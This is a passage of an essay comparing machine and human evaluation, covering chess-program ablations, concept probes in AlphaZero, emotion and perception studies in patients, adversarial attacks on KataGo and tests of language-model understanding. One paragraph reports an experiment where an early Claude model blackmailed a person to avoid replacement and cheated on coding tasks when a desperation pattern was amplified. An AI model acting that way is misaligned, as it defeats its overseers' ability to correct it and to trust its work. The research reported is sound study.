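The same footnote says that a modern program gets weaker if it loses either its network or its search, but gives no figures. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much weaker programs get without search. They ran a tournament that included three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design. The first version searched as usual, the second only compared the network's values for the positions one move ahead, and the third played the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

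| Program | With search | Position values only | Move probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1992 | 1777 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2858 | 2418 | 2292 |

The numbers are Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Removing the search but keeping the position values lowered AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. With a gap of that size, the full program should take about 93% or 94% of the points against its reduced version. The ratings apply only within this tournament, so they can't be compared with those of human players.

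Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move. It did no search while playing, yet it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. It got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training, so it wasn't playing from a table of stored positions.

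Search had still contributed, because Stockfish had used it to produce the 15 billion judgments in the training data, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. From those judgments, the network learned to recognise at sight what Stockfish had found by looking ahead. A human master's feel for a position may likewise come partly from years of calculating and studying other people's calculations. If so, intuition and calculation are less different than Kasparov assumed in his 1989 prediction.

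*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that a network from the Leela team could recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that a stronger army cannot break, and find the only move that saved the game. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by proposing a move in a single step. The network beat one human player, rated above 2100, by five games to none. When it plays this way, it ranks moves without comparing the positions they lead to, which is still evaluation, though in a less familiar form.

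No comparable experiment keeps a program's search and removes all its evaluation, because the search would have no scores to carry back. Programs with gaps in their evaluation give some idea of the effect. The hardware of Deep Thought 2, a predecessor of Deep Blue, couldn't recognise endings in which each side has one bishop and the bishops move on squares of opposite colours. Such endings are often drawn. Campbell and colleagues patched this gap and similar ones in software. The patch slowed the whole machine and caused errors in its search, but they judged the missing knowledge important enough to keep the patch.

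### Human concepts in a program that learned alone

AlphaZero could have learned to value positions by features that mean nothing to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this with the help of the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and calculated each one's score on many human concepts, such as king safety, mobility and the threat of checkmate. They then trained simple probes to predict these scores from the network's internal activity, much as the Othello researchers had done for the state of the board.

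The probes predicted many concepts well. They predicted the overall score given by Stockfish's old handmade evaluation function with an *r*² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For many concepts, they did better with the network's internal activity than with the raw position, so the network must have partly extracted those concepts itself. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation depended mostly on material, meaning the number and worth of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important later, as they do for many human beginners.

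In 12 of the probe's largest errors, its estimate was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in each case White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function didn't need to allow for the capture, because its search would find it. AlphaZero's network had apparently already taken it into account. A learned system's evaluation can therefore include some of the looking ahead.

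McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes show only a correlation, so the network might contain a concept without using it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this by changing the network's activity. They identified the direction in that activity that corresponded to a strategic theme, and when they strengthened it, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on the theme. The improvement was largest for the directions that had best identified their concept in an earlier test, as one would expect if the network was using the concept to choose its moves.

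They also looked for concepts that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik. The grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones on the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But the study had no control group, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the correct answer was the move AlphaZero would have played. The results are better evidence that people can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves than that the grandmasters learned new concepts from it.

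AlphaZero differed from the grandmasters mostly in its priorities. It gave less weight to material and to getting its king to safety early, and more to space and active pieces. In one position it advanced a pawn in front of its own king, a plan that a grandmaster called "not natural" while explaining why it worked.

AlphaZero and human players learned to play chess well almost independently, yet they arrived at many of the same evaluative concepts, which bears on the earlier question of how many mechanisms can do a demanding job. The comparison is biased towards agreement, because researchers probing for human concepts cannot find concepts they never thought of. Even so, it suggests that any very strong chess player, whatever its mechanism, may need something like the concept of an unsafe king, though there is no sign that the player must also feel uneasy about it.

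### Emotion as a value function

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, compared human emotions to a value function. In machine learning, a value function such as AlphaZero's *v* estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and doesn't have to finish the game to learn that the last move was bad. He suggested that emotions may give people this kind of estimate, and mentioned a patient who lost his emotions and could hardly make decisions.

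He offered this as a possibility, not a theory. He thought that emotions are fairly simple, and that this may be why they are useful in so many situations, including many that evolution never prepared people for. They can also go wrong, as hunger does where food is plentiful.

The comparison supports the argument from the robotic arm in one respect. If emotions are useful because they give an early indication of how things are going, a machine might use a number for the same purpose. But the comparison also limits the argument, because a machine that handled long and varied tasks without any running estimate of its progress would be missing something important.

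Emotion also does more than AlphaZero's *v*, a number that covers one game with one goal and has no effect until the rest of the program uses it to choose a move. Fear covers dangers of every kind, directs attention and prepares the body to run. In people, an emotion often both ranks the options and drives the action, whereas in a chess program separate parts do these two jobs.

### Emotion and preference inside language models

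A language model's task requires it to represent emotions such as embarrassment and grief, which Deep Blue's task did not. To predict the next sentence of an angry letter, a model has to represent in some way that the writer is angry and what angry people tend to say next.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded the patterns of internal activity that went with each one. The patterns also appeared when the model processed other texts where the emotion would fit, including texts that didn't name it.

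The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns. In one test, an early version of the model played an assistant who learns that it is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model resorted to blackmail more often when they strengthened the pattern for desperation and less often when they strengthened the one for calm. Strengthening the desperation pattern also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, sometimes with no trace of emotion in what it wrote. When the model chose between activities, it tended to prefer those that activated patterns for positive emotions, and strengthening those patterns could shift its choice.

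So these representations have some of the effects that emotions have in people. They influence which option the model prefers and how far it will go to reach a goal. The researchers call them functional emotions, and say that the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

The patterns mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, and when the model writes a story they follow the character's emotions. Perhaps, then, strengthening the desperation pattern only makes the model write what a desperate character would do. That may well be right, but the pattern would still affect what the model does, because a model that works as an assistant acts by writing. If it writes as a desperate assistant would, it also sends the blackmailing email. The explanation does weaken any inference from the patterns to a lasting concern of the model's own, since a novelist can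 represent a character's despair accurately and base the plot on it without feeling it.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, and tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of value. Larger models' choices fitted better. For example, these models were less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Probes could predict an outcome's place on the scale from a model's internal activity. When the researchers trained a model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its preferences moved towards the assembly's, including on questions it had not been trained on.

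This is weaker evidence than the study of emotions. The models had to choose, so their answers would have shown a preference even where they had none, and further training changes far more in a network than one representation. The evidence does suggest that large models have a fairly orderly ranking of the outcomes they can describe, across a range of subjects that no chess program deals with.

Training on human text probably explains why these representations look so human. AlphaZero learned what matters in chess from the results of games, while language models learned what matters to people from what people wrote. The picture of a bloodless machine therefore fits today's most widely used systems least. A robotic arm trained on millions of recordings of human arms might also develop something that behaved like a pulse, and one would then have to find out whether it carried anything, as blood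 does.

### Evaluation, motivation and appreciation

Expert game programs clearly have a sense of what is better and worse, and they play worse when it is poor. It ranges in form from hand-set values to a learned forecast, and its content partly overlaps with that of human experts. Machines can therefore judge a chess position, contrary to critics who say they can't understand chess because they lack this ability. The claim that skill needs no sense of value is also wrong, if it refers to evaluation.

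Motivation does several jobs. A human player needs it to keep practising for years. AlphaZero practised because engineers had started a training program that ran until it finished, so in this role passion is like blood, which a robotic arm works without. Motivation also helps people decide how much effort and risk a situation deserves, and Deep Blue had small mechanisms for that. A table called "contempt" changed the value of a draw according to the opponent and the state of the match. If the score of its best move suddenly fell, the machine could continue past its normal thinking time, up to a limit that Campbell and colleagues called the "panic time target". This response only added thinking time, whereas alarm might have lost Kasparov the game.

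Motivation also helps get things finished, and a machine that lacks it can fail to do so. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes reached positions in which several moves were almost certain to win. It gave them all the top score and had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. A person eager to win would have finished the game. The researchers solved the problem with a rule that served the same purpose as eagerness but involved no feeling. Whenever the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish chose the move.

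AlphaZero had a milder version of the same trait. Schut and colleagues observe that it "does not care about how quickly the game finishes", because nothing in its training rewarded a faster win. Grandmasters simplify a winning position partly because they get tired. AlphaZero doesn't get tired, and some of its slow wins involved plans that tired people wouldn't consider.

None of these programs shows any sign of caring about chess in Haugeland's sense. The question is more open for language models. They have internal states that resemble emotions in their effects, but those states seem to be tied to whatever the model is writing at the time, and nobody has shown that anything is at stake for the model itself.

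Appreciation, the grasp of why something is good, is the hardest to judge. One position in the study by Schut and colleagues shows how close AlphaZero comes to it. A grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back. This seemingly pointless detour matters because in one line White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because Black's pawn advance has exposed the king, and White would be lost if the pawn were still on its starting square.

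AlphaZero's choice therefore depended on the fact that makes the move good, and would presumably have been different without it. That dependence is a large part of grasping a reason. The missing part is the explanation, which AlphaZero could not give because it could only produce more moves. The grandmaster, after seeing the calculations, called the move "clever" and said what it provoked and why that mattered.

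Language models, by contrast, can explain well why a sacrifice works or why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, so they do well in the kind of examination that Turing imagined. But an explanation may not describe what produced the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolroom method of carrying the one, although it had used the mixture of rough and exact mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe. People also give reasons that weren't the real ones, so this doesn't prove that a model never appreciates anything, but it does mean that a good explanation is not enough evidence by itself. A better test is to alter the representation of the supposed reason inside the model and see whether the judgment changes, as AlphaZero's moves did when researchers strengthened its concepts.

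## Whether people who lack the feeling lose the understanding

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human chess players need passion. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that if a rising player suddenly lost it, "a necessary gear would have been ripped out" of that player's way of thinking. They don't say what else the player would lose. She might stop studying and resign games she could have saved, yet still be able to explain any position. Or the positions might stop making sense to her. Only the second outcome would suggest that understanding chess depends on caring about it.

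Nobody has run that experiment, but some people lack a particular feeling or experience, either from birth or because of an injury. Their knowledge of the subject may be intact, they may have it but fail to use it, or they may have learned it differently from everyone else. Part of it may also be missing with nothing to make up for it, as critics of machine understanding would expect.

### Patients who know better and choose worse

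Damasio's patients come closest to the imagined chess player, because they lost some of their emotional response as adults. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes people who had been intelligent and successful before damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Afterwards they had trouble planning a day's work, chose friends and partners badly, and lost money and social standing. Their IQ, memory, language and logic remained normal, but they showed little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio suspected that this had impaired their decisions.

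Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). When a situation turns out well or badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of situation and the emotion that came with it. He places these links in the ventromedial cortex. When a similar situation comes up, the link reactivates the emotion, either by changing the body or by producing the pattern of brain activity that such a change would cause. The emotion marks an imagined outcome as good or bad. The person may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence the choice without being noticed. Either way, it rules out some options early, so the person has fewer to reason about.

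Damasio writes that without markers, the options "become virtually equalized", and the person has to work through them all by logic, which is slow and prone to error. The chess network that gave every winning move the top score had a similar problem, and it kept switching between winning plans.

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced what became known as the Iowa gambling task to measure the patients' difficulty. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the schedule of penalties or that the game stops after 100 cards.

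| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Penalties in the first 10 cards | five, from $150 to $350 | one of $1,250 | five of $50 | one of $250 |
| Net result after 10 cards | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as C and D but lose money overall. The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, then moved mostly to C and D. A patient known as E.V.R. and six others with similar damage kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain injury in general was not the cause. E.V.R. played no better when he repeated the task a month later, the day after that, and after six months, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

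The patients noticed their losses. After a large penalty they avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy players did, but they returned to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences and chose based on immediate prospects.

The sample was small, and the researchers had selected patients already known to make bad decisions, so the study can't show how often such damage has this effect. It also didn't measure what the patients knew about the decks. In a later experiment, published in 1997, the same group stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, as Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) emphasise in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*.

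A person can keep choosing deck B and still understand that it is bad, because people often act against what they understand. Doctors who smoke, for example, know that it is harmful. E.V.R. also did about as well as healthy people on social problems and ethical dilemmas that researchers described to him, so his understanding of other people wasn't limited to reciting rules.

But E.V.R. had learned about people before his injury, when his emotions were normal. The Iowa researchers later studied two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities and came from stable homes, but they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment and could suggest few ways to resolve a conflict with another person. Two people can't establish much, especially since their injuries differed. Still, the contrast with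 E.V.R. suggests that people may need certain feelings to acquire some kinds of social understanding, and can keep that understanding after they lose the feelings.

### What healthy players know about the decks

In the 1997 experiment, the researchers also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to show a stronger response before choosing from a bad deck, and to prefer the good decks, while they apparently still couldn't say which were which. The patients reacted after seeing what a card had won or lost, but they never developed the response before choosing. The researchers concluded that unconscious feelings guide healthy people towards good choices before conscious knowledge does.

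Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group's questions had been too vague. The group had asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and someone with a tentative idea has little reason to mention it in reply. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students those same questions during the game and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. After the first 20 cards, and every ten after that, the second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and said which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one.

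Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice to one from either of the two decks that had paid the player best so far. Early in the game, the $100 decks are ahead, so a sensible player should prefer them.

Each time Maia and McClelland asked, most of the students already knew which decks were best, and their answers were more reliable than their choices. Nearly all who chose well could also give figures that would justify the choice, so there was no need to suppose that an unconscious feeling had guided them. This doesn't prove that feelings played no part, since the students might have known the right answer and still chosen by feel. Maia and McClelland did not test patients or take skin measurements.

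They also challenged the interpretation of the patients' play. The penalty for a bad card comes as soon as the player turns it over, so a player who ignored the future and considered only the next card's likely result should still learn to avoid decks A and B. They suggested that patients have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Deck B is well suited to exposing this difficulty, because it pays $100 a card with no penalty until about the ninth card, which costs $1,250. In an earlier, simpler experiment, patients with frontal damage learned which of two patterns earned points. When the experimenters switched the points to the other pattern, the patients could report the change but didn't adapt to it.

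In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) found that this difficulty largely explained the poor play of patients with ventromedial damage. When they reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, these patients played about as well as healthy people. If a lack of emotional markers were enough to ruin their play, they should still have played poorly with the reordered cards.

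In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues argued that giving up a choice that used to pay requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They also said that the hypothesis had never depended on whether healthy players' knowledge was conscious, and that its main support came from patients who had lost emotion but kept their intellect. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, so the signal needn't involve any bodily state. They claimed only that the evidence didn't require the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

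Healthy players are a rather unsteady standard of comparison. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted the students' choices deck by deck. Those who answered the original Iowa questions took on average 27 cards from the bad deck B, almost the same as the 28 they took from the good deck D. Cards from both decks win nine times out of ten, and Chiu and colleagues think the students were following the frequency of wins. These students had normal emotions but took only about 59 of their 100 cards from the good decks. The evidence from other games is also mixed. The Psychologist reported on three studies by Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow in which people decided how far to pump up a balloon. The studies gave little support to the idea that bodily reactions shape such decisions.

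The two sides disagree about what connects knowledge to action. But both accept that some of these patients know which choice is better and don't make it, which is what matters for the question of understanding. It also suggests that a chess player without passion might know how to find the best move but not bother to, or might drift away from the game. Deep Blue could not fail in that way, because its program made it play the move with the best score. A lack of emotion can be an advantage even in people. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks in which patients with ventromedial damage decide better than healthy people, which recalls Kasparov's complaint that the machine wasn't scared by illusory threats.

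### Music without pleasure

Some people hear music normally but get no pleasure from it. Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues (2014), in *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, compared three groups of ten people, who reported unusually little, average or unusually great pleasure from music. The first group were not depressed and enjoyed other things. They perceived music normally, but they gave low ratings to pieces that other people love, and their bodies didn't respond to the music. When they played for money, they responded like everyone else.

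Brain scans gave a similar result. In *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia*, Martínez-Molina, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2016) scanned three groups of 15 people. In the group that got no pleasure from music, the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, was less active than usual during music but normally active during a gambling game, so these people didn't simply enjoy everything less.

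*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes a person known as BW, who may be the most extreme case on record. BW scored −9 on a questionnaire about the rewards of music, where the average score is 50. On another questionnaire, about physical pleasures in general, about 91% of BW's answers to questions involving sound indicated a lack of pleasure, compared with 22% of the other answers, which is within the normal range.

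These people's difficulty is confined to music, so they separate perception from pleasure more cleanly than Damasio's patients separate knowledge from emotion. But perceiving music normally is only a small part of understanding it. In the usual tests, listeners judge whether two short tunes are the same or whether a note is out of key. A listener could do well on these without knowing why a pianist lingers before the last chord. A better test of appreciation would have people like BW judge which of two performances is more moving and explain why. If they agreed with other listeners, pleasure would not be necessary for appreciating music, even if people usually learn to appreciate it through pleasure.

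According to *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged*, people with musical anhedonia, who get little or no pleasure from listening to music, still want to move to a good rhythm. That urge may be a feeling that helps them judge music, so they aren't quite comparable to a machine that feels nothing.

### Colour without sight

Philosophers have long used people born blind as examples of what only experience can teach. John Locke told of a blind man who studied hard to learn what colours were and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that a person who had never had the sensation could learn the word but not the idea.

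*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, reports an experiment in which 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people sorted animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about shape and texture, but not about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, we would expect more agreement about colour, because it is the easiest of these features to put into words. The blind participants' errors suggested that they were reasoning from the kind of animal and where it lives.

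Kim, Bedny and colleagues then asked about explanations as well as facts in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned in much the same way about what colours are for and where they come from. Both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars. A banana's colour is part of its nature and a stop sign's colour serves a purpose, whereas a car's colour is mostly a matter of taste. The blind participants also drew similar conclusions about invented objects and gave similar reasons.

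If understanding is defined as a grasp of how things in a domain are connected, the blind participants understood a good deal about colour, perhaps more than a sighted child who can name the colour of every fruit in a bowl. They lacked some arbitrary facts and the ability to recognise a colour by looking. This fits Lewis's account of tasting Vegemite, in which someone without the experience lacks an identifiable ability.

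Of the cases so far, this is the clearest example of people acquiring knowledge in another way. It is weaker evidence about value, because seeing yellow isn't a judgment that something is good. The banana experiment also doesn't show whether a person blind from birth could appreciate why a painter put a particular yellow next to a particular blue, which is a harder question.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

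Pain brings the question closer to value, because understanding what pain is includes understanding that it is bad. A few people are born unable to feel it. They can break a bone or burn a hand without noticing, and often injure themselves badly as children. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 of them with people who have normal sensitivity to pain.

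The patients rated how painful situations would be from verbal descriptions, and their ratings didn't differ from the comparison group's. They were also about as likely to see pain in other people's faces. But when they watched videos of painful accidents in which the victim didn't visibly or audibly react, their ratings were lower on average and varied more from one person to another, and the scenes disturbed them less.

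The patients could tell from words and faces how much something hurt, but were less able to tell from the accident alone. A person with normal sensitivity who sees a finger caught in a door may not need any other cue. The patients seem to have learned about pain largely from what other people say and do, and without that information their understanding of new cases was weaker, though not absent.

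The higher the patients scored for emotional empathy on a questionnaire, the more pain they attributed to others, while the comparison group showed no such relation. When Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 patients for *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), those with more empathy showed stronger activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region whose loss Damasio had studied, while they looked at injured body parts. The patients who judged pain best appear to have done so by drawing on other feelings, so the study doesn't show that a creature with no feelings would do as well.

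### Imagery tasks without images

Most people work out how many windows their home has by picturing it and counting. People with *aphantasia* have few or no voluntary mental images, but they can usually give the number too. In *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010), the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues described an early case, a retired surveyor called MX who had suddenly become unable to picture things. He did normally on standard tests of visual imagery and visual memory. He could also tell whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles, but he didn't take longer as the angle between them increased, as people usually do. He was presumably solving the problem in some way other than rotating a mental image.

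MX had been able to form images for most of his life. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues studied a larger group online (*Quantifying aphantasia through drawing*, 2021). They showed photographs of rooms to 61 people with aphantasia and 52 people with ordinary imagery, who then drew the rooms from memory. Those with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they put things in the right places and were less likely to add something that wasn't in the photograph. Their knowledge of the rooms therefore differed in content, and was worse in some respects and better in another.

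Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson measured skin conductance, as the Iowa group had, while people sat in the dark reading frightening stories (*The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, 2021). Skin conductance rose in readers with ordinary imagery and hardly changed in those with aphantasia, though both groups, of about 20 people each, reacted to frightening pictures. The researchers didn't test comprehension, but readers with aphantasia can presumably tell that a swimmer is in danger when a shark approaches. If so, people can follow a frightening story without the bodily alarm that usually goes with it. Haugeland could accept this, because he required readers to have something at stake in their lives, not to react physically to every story.

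People with aphantasia might have images without noticing them, and some might use those images to solve imagery tasks as other people do. The skin measurements are some evidence against this, since even an unnoticed image of a shark might be expected to produce some reaction, but the possibility is difficult to rule out.

### Other feelings and borrowed knowledge

Unlike Deep Blue, all of these people care about some things. BW enjoys most things that don't involve sound, people born without pain can be frightened or lonely, and even E.V.R. avoided a deck right after it cost him money. The studies therefore test whether a particular feeling is necessary for understanding the subject it usually goes with, not whether a being must care about something to understand anything. They also don't test Haugeland's claim about embarrassment, since none of these groups lacked that feeling.

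If a language model has no feelings at all, no human case resembles it closely enough to show that it could understand as people do. In the pain study, the patients who managed best seem to have used one feeling to make up for the absence of another, so people who manage despite lacking one feeling might not manage if they lacked them all.

The participants had also learned from people with the experience they lacked. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, and much of what they know about colour depends on a language that sighted people made. A model trained on human text depends on others even more, since nearly everything it has to go on about colour, pain or embarrassment comes from people who had seen or felt them. Its success would show at most that an individual learner can do without the experience. It would leave open whether anyone could have understood these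 things if nobody had ever had the experience. AlphaZero avoids this limit because it learned chess without human games, but it could do that because the rules of chess determine who has won.

This dependence on others doesn't make the understanding any less the learner's own. Nearly everyone's knowledge of childbirth, war or the Antarctic also comes partly from other people. Sometimes people can do without such a community. People with ordinary eyesight can't see ultraviolet, and bees can't describe what they see, yet biologists used cameras and filters to discover that many flowers have ultraviolet patterns, and they can explain how the patterns guide bees.

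Memory is also easier to mistake for understanding in a model trained on text than in a blind person. A blind participant who forgets that bananas are yellow but reasons well about the colours of invented objects clearly relies on more than remembered phrases. A model's training text may contain "yellow banana" thousands of times, so naming the colour correctly is very weak evidence that the model understands colour. Questions about invented objects would be a fairer test of both models and blind people.

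## Whether a different mechanism shows itself in different failures

People born unable to feel pain judged injuries less well when the victim showed no reaction, apparently because they had learned about pain from other people's words and faces. A machine that does a human job through a different mechanism should also make different mistakes, just as a robotic arm can fail because its motor burns out but not because it loses blood.

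If the arm analogy holds, a machine without a human-like sense of value won't fail the way a person who had lost theirs would. It may still fail in other ways, so both sides can claim its odd mistakes as evidence. A defender of the analogy can treat a mistake that no person would make as a sign of a different mechanism. On this view, the mistake doesn't show that the machine lacks understanding, just as a burnt-out motor doesn't show that arms need blood. A critic can take the same mistake to show that the machine's successes never came from understanding. Either side can explain any failure this way, so the details of particular failures matter.

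### A ring of stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and much of the skill is judging which groups are safe.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. Like AlphaZero, it learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict replies when it looked ahead. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

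The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker had learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, somewhat as Kasparov had exploited Deep Blue's in 1996, but it had not learned to play Go well and loses to human amateurs.

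The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from records of the games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

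KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions, but after more training the attacker won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, training new attackers against each.

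| Defence | Steps of search per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, mostly handmade (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

All three attackers won by capturing rings. To a person, the rings differ only subtly and are equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one kind could still lose to another. Another attacker used a quite different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attacker won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though that version used only 512 steps of search.

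KataGo's developer had suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on larger groups. He suspected the cause was the type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, the type of network that language models use, which can relate distant points directly. It had the same weakness, so they now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges in a way that exposes the error. The latest KataGo they tested was from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions are less vulnerable.

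### Defining a concept and misapplying it

KataGo can't explain what makes a group safe, but language models can explain concepts well. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models can also apply the concepts they explain. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that they didn't. The researchers named such cases after Potemkin villages, the fake settlements that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress his empress.

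Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions can show that a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get all her examples wrong in the same way. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and call the correct one *f*\*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches *f*\* on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f*\* on a keystone but not everywhere. A machine that misunderstands a concept in ways people don't can therefore pass an exam written for people.

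They took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under set conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong when asked whether something was an example of the concept, which was reported as a 55% failure rate on a scale where 100% means guessing.

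In a second test, models wrote and answered new questions, then graded their own answers. The rate was 0.62, again on the doubled scale. An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, converts this back to 0.31, meaning that the grade was wrong or inconsistent 31% of the time. It also notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contradicted themselves less. In a related test, a model produced an example of a concept and then judged whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the reasoning model o3-mini about 2%, but o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the self-grading test.

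A bigger problem is that the study has no human comparison group. Its definition of a keystone implies that people who can define a concept can also apply it, but the researchers checked this only by looking at examples of the models' errors. Psychology students who can define the sunk cost fallacy surely miss some instances of it, particularly in material like the study's, which included online forum posts asking whether the writer is overreacting.

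Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a definition may not be enough, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without understanding it. They therefore tried also requiring several correct applications, which improved the results only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly, which a model with 90% accuracy would do only about 35% of the time.

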